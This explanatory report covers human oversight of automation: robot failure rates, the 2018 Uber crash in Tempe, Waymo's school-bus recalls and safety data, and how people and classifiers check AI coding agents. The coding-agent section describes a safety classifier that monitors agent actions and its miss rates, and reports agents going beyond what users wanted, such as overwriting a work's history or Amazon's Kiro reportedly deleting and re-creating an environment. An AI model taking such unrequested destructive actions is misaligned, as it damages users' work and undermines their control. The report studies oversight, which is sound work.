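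A car needs many parts. If a sequence has ten tasks, each with a 96% chance of success, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.96^10 ≈ 66%

so about one sequence in three contains a failure. To complete 99% of the sequences, the robot would have to succeed at about 99.9% of the individual tasks, which means cutting its failure rate from 4% to 0.1%.

The next table shows what this could mean on a line that builds 60 cars an hour, with ten brackets in each car, if a person takes two minutes to deal with each failure.

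| Success per bracket | Sets of ten with no failure | Failures per hour | Human work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 24 | 48 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 6 | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.6 | About 1 minute |

If a person needs five seconds to pick a bracket, picking all 600 by hand would take 50 minutes. At a 96% success rate, the robots would therefore save almost no labour. Most of the saving comes between 96% and 99%, and the company practically needs a person nearby until the rate is above 99%.

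The remaining failures are also the hardest to remove. Engineers can often eliminate many failures at once by fixing a common cause, such as a badly placed camera. The failures left after that tend to have many different, unusual causes, like a bent bracket or two brackets stuck together with oil, and each may need its own solution. Testing also takes longer, since by the earlier arithmetic it takes about 3,000 failure-free picks to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. Going from 99% to 99.9% would save only about 11 minutes of work an hour here, so a factory might sensibly leave those failures to a person.

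Failures are unlikely to be fully independent. If they cluster, for example because one bin is badly lit, more than 66% of the sequences will be free of them. A robot that notices a failed pick can also try again. If it noticed every failure and had the same chance of success on a second attempt, its success rate per bracket would rise to

1 − 0.04² = 99.84%

and about 98% of the sequences would succeed, with no improvement in its ability to pick up brackets. Detecting failures may therefore be a cheaper goal than preventing them.

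Companies are already planning to use more of these machines. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO, a logistics company, could put up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed. A dropped part is easy to notice, but if a robot puts the wrong bracket in a slot, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone tries to fit the bracket to a car. Shingo's methods would work here for robots as well as people. A scale under the container could reveal a missing bracket, and a slot shaped for one kind of bracket would keep out other kinds.

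## Driverless cars: inattentive test drivers and rare failures

Unlike a factory robot that drops a bracket, a car at 44 mph can't wait for someone to correct its mistake, so companies that test self-driving cars put a fallback operator in the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, while the operator's phone was streaming a television show, a test car that Uber had built from a Volvo SUV hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

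### Six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of the crash. The car's sensors detected the woman it hit when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
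| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects. The software also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

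The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits. In that situation, Uber's design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown, and did not allow hard braking just to soften the impact.

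The pause sounds decisive, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. If it had started braking as soon as it registered the emergency, the car would have slowed by about

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s ≈ 8 mph

from 43 mph to 35 mph. It actually hit her at 39 mph. The four seconds lost to reclassification mattered more. When Uber simulated the crash with revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

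The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes. These switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and kept Volvo's system on.

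### A person as the last safeguard

Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber had restricted its own, so Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency. Otherwise, she had very little to do. The automation disengaged once, about 19 minutes before the crash. After she restarted it, the tablet that connected her to the system needed no input. Her job was to hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and watch a route she had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode.

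A camera inside the car recorded the test driver looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. In those five seconds, the car travelled more than 300 feet.

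The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

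Streaming television at work is far worse than the lapses of attention in the laboratory experiments, but Uber had good reason to expect operators to break its rule against using a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators doing so, even though supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance.

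About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. Until then, a second operator sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. The new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do, and using one person per car let Uber run more cars. But the second person could also have spotted a hazard, and probably made it harder for the driver to use a phone unnoticed. When Uber resumed testing that December, it went back to two operators and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

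### Taking over after doing nothing

Even an operator who follows the rules needs time to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. People took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They took less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

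The average takeover time is close to the two to four seconds available in Tempe. Most of these studies used simulators, and many participants probably expected to take over at some point. An operator who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks may well be slower, much as airline pilots were slower than Boeing had assumed.

Drivers can also take over quickly but badly. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to become stable after automation switched off. Like Bainbridge's plant operators at the start of a shift, a driver who has been passive has to regain a feel for the system, in this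 case the car, and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

Ordinary drivers face the same problem with *partial automation*, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, lent 14 people Teslas with Autopilot for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but did not reliably become more attentive between warnings.

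### What a camera can see

Some cars monitor attention by detecting whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. A camera that tracks the eyes is better, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Uber installed such cameras after the crash. If the operator looked away for several seconds, the cameras triggered a warning and sent a report to a supervisor.

A camera like this would have caught the operator's 26.5-second glance about 23 minutes before the crash, but it would have been much less useful just before the impact. If it had sounded an alarm after she had looked down for three seconds, she would have heard it three seconds before the impact. With an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, she would have acted with only 0.3 seconds left. The camera would therefore probably help most before an emergency, by changing operators' habits or helping to get careless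 operators off the road.

A camera also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at a hazard intends to respond to it. In the test-track study *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), participants supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object, which the car did not avoid. Of 76 drivers who had to supervise the system, 21 crashed while looking at the object, so a monitoring camera would have rated them as attentive. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Some apparently trusted the car to avoid the object until it was too late.

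Around 2013, Google's driverless car project let employees commute in partially automated cars and filmed them. John Krafcik, who later ran the project's successor company, Waymo, said the videos showed people putting on make-up, using their phones and falling asleep. As a result, the project stopped working on systems that needed a driver to take over and concentrated on cars that could do without one.

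### Waymo and the school buses

Removing the driver eliminates driver inattention but also removes someone who might notice a software defect. By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company had tested its software over billions of simulated miles. The following month, it released an update that made some cars drive past stopped school buses. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road.

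Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had a feature meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way.

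As on the A330, a change to one part of the software created a hazard. In the cars, the change affected a feature that had not caused this problem before. The earlier 100 million miles did not help reveal the hazard because the cars had driven them with different software.

Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, soon after the update had reached most of the fleet. It identified the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the formal recall in December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

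The school district in Austin, Texas, doubted that the correction had worked. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), five of the first 19 violations the district recorded came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the problem was solved. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but the 20th citation came on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished the update. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported.

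One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for an Austin school bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

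The car correctly stopped for the bus, then passed it illegally after a worker gave it the wrong answer. The human check introduced the error, as when a doctor overrules an AI's correct diagnosis. Investigators have not yet said why the worker answered wrongly. Five cars driven by people also passed the bus, which suggests that the offence is common.

The November correction may therefore have fixed the defect that Waymo found but left other causes of cars illegally passing school buses. Another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the correction was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the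 correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a violation does not always lead to a citation. The NTSB opened a separate investigation in January 2026, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after that.

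In June 2026, Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Another recall in November covered 4,488 cars, after 11 cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, writes that Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. Like the return to older software on the A320, this restriction protects people before engineers have finished a repair.

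### How many miles would be enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula used earlier for flight software, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes

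3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for more demanding claims.

| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

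The last row assumes that the company wants an 80% chance that the test will succeed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before putting them into service.

Waymo's fleet is much larger than the 100 cars in the example. By early 2026, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. If about 3,500 cars then averaged 150 miles a day, the total would have reached around 350 million by December. This rough estimate is more than the first distance in the table and about 3% of the last.

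The distance in the first row is also enough only if nobody dies. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him. Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's driving. With two deaths, the 95% upper bound is about 6.3/*T*, which raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 580 million.

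That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once even if several vehicles were involved. A larger fleet would shorten the wait. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, which at 150 miles a day each would cover 11 billion miles in about ten years. But data collected over ten years would mostly apply to software that Waymo had already replaced.

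### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Driverless cars can fail in these ways and still be safer than human drivers, who also pass school buses and cause many serious crashes. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared two policies, one allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers and the other waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios, waiting led to many more deaths, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades.

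Researchers can test this sooner with injuries, which are far more common than deaths. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's record up to January 2025 with human drivers' record in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
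|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any reported injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The study found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than the human baseline. But Waymo employees conducted the study using mileage the company supplied, and several choices about the baseline affect the result.

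The researchers assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, and raised the human rate to match. Without this adjustment, the 96% reduction would be about 94%. A Waymo car also has no driver to injure and often has no passengers, which lowers its injury count even if it crashes just as often. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show better driving. The airbag figures are almost as good, and having fewer people in the car affects them less.

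A more serious objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, so a car could beat it without matching a careful, sober driver. Suppose drunk drivers account for 30% of the serious crashes in the baseline. Removing those crashes, while leaving the mileage about the same, would change the reduction from 85% to

1 − 0.15/0.7 ≈ 79%

and the lower end of the confidence interval from 39% to about 13%. Waymo would still come out ahead, but the size of its advantage over sober drivers would be very uncertain.

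Insurance claims provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, so older cars in the baseline explain little of the difference.

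There is good evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads they used up to early 2025. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and the data do not cover the freeway service that Waymo opened to the public later that year. Crash statistics also leave out incidents in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even if it comes close to a child.

A good average also gives little warning when an update makes the cars worse. Suppose a company tries new software on 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, and the fleet normally has one serious crash every 30 million miles. At that rate, those 100 cars would take more than five years, on average, to have one such crash. The company therefore has to track more frequent signs of trouble, such as traffic violations. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded every vehicle that passed illegally. They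 did not depend on Waymo's software or staff, and they kept recording violations after Waymo had said that the problem was fixed.

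## People approving and reviewing the work of AI coding agents

The remote worker who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus faced one yes-or-no question, while programmers who use AI coding agents may face dozens or hundreds a day. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes a goal, such as fixing a bug, and then edits files and runs commands until the job appears finished.

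People approve or refuse an AI coding agent's individual actions while it works, mainly to prevent immediate damage such as deleted data. They also review the finished code before anyone uses it, to find defects that would cause trouble later.

### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to require users' permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a separate AI program called a classifier determines which actions to block, the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid professional testers.

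The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown.

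| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester to the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the two checks were somewhat dependent.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when in the session each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

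A bigger doubt is that the testers were working in somebody else's test environment, where a destructive command could not harm anything of their own. A tester who assumed the environment was disposable could reasonably approve almost any command. Developers guarding their own files would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody has measured how many more.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were safe. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts turned off, which is stronger evidence that commands often go unreviewed. Without the classifier, nothing would check the commands in those sessions.

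Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But they also reject plans when they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure the share of flawed plans they catch.

### The company's interest and the classifier's misses

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The study also reports only the share of dangerous commands that each check stopped, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

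Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly answers this objection. The classifier has a quick first stage that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reconsiders what the first flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 commands from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless commands blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
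|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage spares users about 800 false alarms in 10,000 harmless commands but lets more unwanted actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who only asked Claude to tidy up some work had not agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. Users are better placed to judge what they agreed to because they know what they meant.

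Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This supports the experiment's result, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their projects could explain part of the gap.

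The classifier's advantage also depends on how much more work people give the agent. At the rates in the experiment, auto mode would let through as many dangerous commands as the testers did if people ran

0.864 / 0.110 ≈ 7.8

times as many commands. Auto mode exists partly so that agents can run for hours unattended, so for some users an increase of that size is plausible.

The evidence convincingly shows that a classifier does better than a person who clicks through prompts with nothing at stake, but not that it does better than a careful developer. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

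### Reviewing finished code

Reviewers of finished code usually have more time, and they can run it. *Looks Fine to Me* describes an experiment in which 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that its code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a defect that the tests missed in two. Participants had to pass the tests before submitting the code, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

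Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have done little to identify the missed defects.

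One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge would expose this error, even though cancellations were part of the task. A participant could find it by reading the code closely, or by trying something like a charge followed by an equal refund, seeing that the total was not zero, and understanding why.

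The researchers traced how far participants got in all the silent-defect cases.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.

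Few participants skipped checking completely. In the largest group of misses, 23 of the 43, participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In another five, the participant had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not understand what it meant. Some participants in the process-plant experiments similarly opened the right information and still followed wrong advice.

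Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, which was the easiest. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a program that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. The agent's code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes. The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

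### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, people said that an obvious AI mistake made them start checking again. The experiment gives only weak support for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), but the one-in-11 result comes from just six people. Across all tasks, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

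Feedback had a clearer effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the gain may come from practice, or from learning that the study contained traps.

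A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, probably a far higher rate than developers see in ordinary work with a good agent, so the prevalence effect may make reviewers at work do worse than the participants did. On the other hand, developers usually know their own projects and have to deal with the consequences of their reviews, whereas one participant said the experimental tasks felt low stakes.

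Programmers were also overconfident in another experiment. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines stating a condition that should always hold in a program. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both. Adding plain-English explanations did not help overall.

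### Defects and effort at work

AI-written code probably has more problems for reviewers to find. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues per change in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. CodeRabbit's own software counted the issues, and many were minor, so the figure does not measure the rate of serious defects. Coding agents have also improved since then.

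Other companies' data suggest that review has become a bottleneck. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reported in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes, while the time spent in review rose by 91%. The increase in review time may be due to changes waiting in queues as much as to reviewers reading more closely.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. They described a move from writing code to supervising it, but the amount of code review did not rise. Verification took a larger share of their work mainly because writing took a smaller one. If the same developers now produce more code, each change gets less attention.

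Checking an AI's work is also tiring. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant increased the workload of people trying to understand a program, regardless of the program's size or their experience. Besides understanding the code, they had to manage the assistant and compare its answers with their own reading. *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), cited in *Looks Fine to Me*, also links repeated verification to mental load and fatigue. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through results line by line because "I'm accountable for it".

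### Amazon's outages

Amazon's experience in 2025 and 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an AI, a person or a missing check caused a failure. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down in one region. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times later reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the outage by deciding to "delete and re-create the environment".

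Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" (misconfigured access controls) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The two accounts can be reconciled, because too much access can let an agent choose a destructive action, and both the access and the choice contribute to the damage. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

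In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one of them nearly six hours long. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, an Amazon executive wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

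Some of this remains unresolved. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting called to discuss it. The sign-off rule may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped, or the note may have been badly worded. The evidence is therefore too uncertain to cite Amazon, as many news stories did, as a company that responded to AI failures by requiring senior approval. The rule on access to production is better documented because Amazon announced it itself.

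A few months later, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on repeated human approval. He told The Register that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He would keep human approval for cases that really need it. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes his alternative, in which each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, logs record whom it was acting for, and that person remains responsible for what it does.

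Hembree also points out that Amazon sells AI agents, which are worth less to customers if a person has to approve every step. Still, Brandwine's view fits both the laboratory evidence and Amazon's rule. Decisions to grant access to production are infrequent and have large consequences, and a colleague can give them more thought than someone approving dozens of commands in an afternoon can give to each command.

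An Amazon memo to its engineers, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", although it adds that they currently correlate with good results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants did extra checking in 65 of 71 cases, so a count of reviews would have suggested that review was going very well.

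### Better tests

A failing test makes a silent defect visible, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily spotted visible defects. Tests can also make review easier. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who saw tests alongside an AI's code reported less mental effort when judging it.

Tests can miss errors when the agent writes them. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the agent to write tests, ran them and took a pass as proof that the code was correct. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which AI-written tests reflected the errors that the model tends to make and neglected other kinds. An agent that has misunderstood refunds may well write a test that expects the wrong total. The paper therefore recommends that people write a precise specification that a machine can check the code against. Their work then affects every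 later check, but a mistake in the specification also becomes more dangerous, as it was on the A330.

Mathematical tools can find defects that nobody would think to test. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS system that combines language models with automated reasoning, which uses logic to prove or disprove statements about a program. The system found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, many of them in code that rarely runs because it handles failures. Some of these bugs depend on the order in which several machines act. A single round of one standard method for getting three machines to agree on a value can unfold in more than 90,000 orders, too many for a human or AI reviewer to consider one by one. Brooker writes that leading AI models miss such bugs when they work alone, but AWS, which sells the system, has not published how many the models miss.

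### A second AI as the reviewer

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human code reviewers. It concedes that a model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make, and suggests requiring several agents based on different models to all agree. But Knight and Leveson showed that programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, so the benefit of using different models has to be measured.

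In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors. Each agent wrote solutions, then reviewed its own and the other's. The reviewer could change the program but not run it. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

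| Writer | No review | Claude reviewed | Codex reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex failed 33 problems. It repaired 21 of them when it reviewed its own drafts, so a second copy of a model can catch some errors that the first copy missed. Claude repaired 26 when it reviewed the same drafts. Claude failed only ten problems, and Claude and Codex each repaired three of those, so using a different reviewer brought no advantage there.

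Codex's review made Claude's work worse because it broke 13 of the 106 correct programs. By the formula given earlier for doctors, a reviewer improves work that is 91.4% correct only if it fixes errors at more than 10.6 times the rate at which it breaks correct answers. Codex fixed 30% of the incorrect programs and broke 12% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 2.4. A reviewer allowed to run tests would probably break fewer programs.

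Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much AI reviewers' findings overlap, using 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code and tutorials, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model shared about 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors. When a leading model from another company did one of the two reviews instead, they found 56.7%.

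The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the apparent benefit of diversity may only reflect that the outside model was the better reviewer. Song also discarded one set of records because he could not confirm that they were unedited, and he could not fully verify some others. Because he planted the errors, the experiment shows how much reviewers overlap but not whether they miss the errors that models make naturally.

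Evidence on models' natural errors is less encouraging. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly answering multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed about a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, so models that make different mistakes may become harder to find as models improve.

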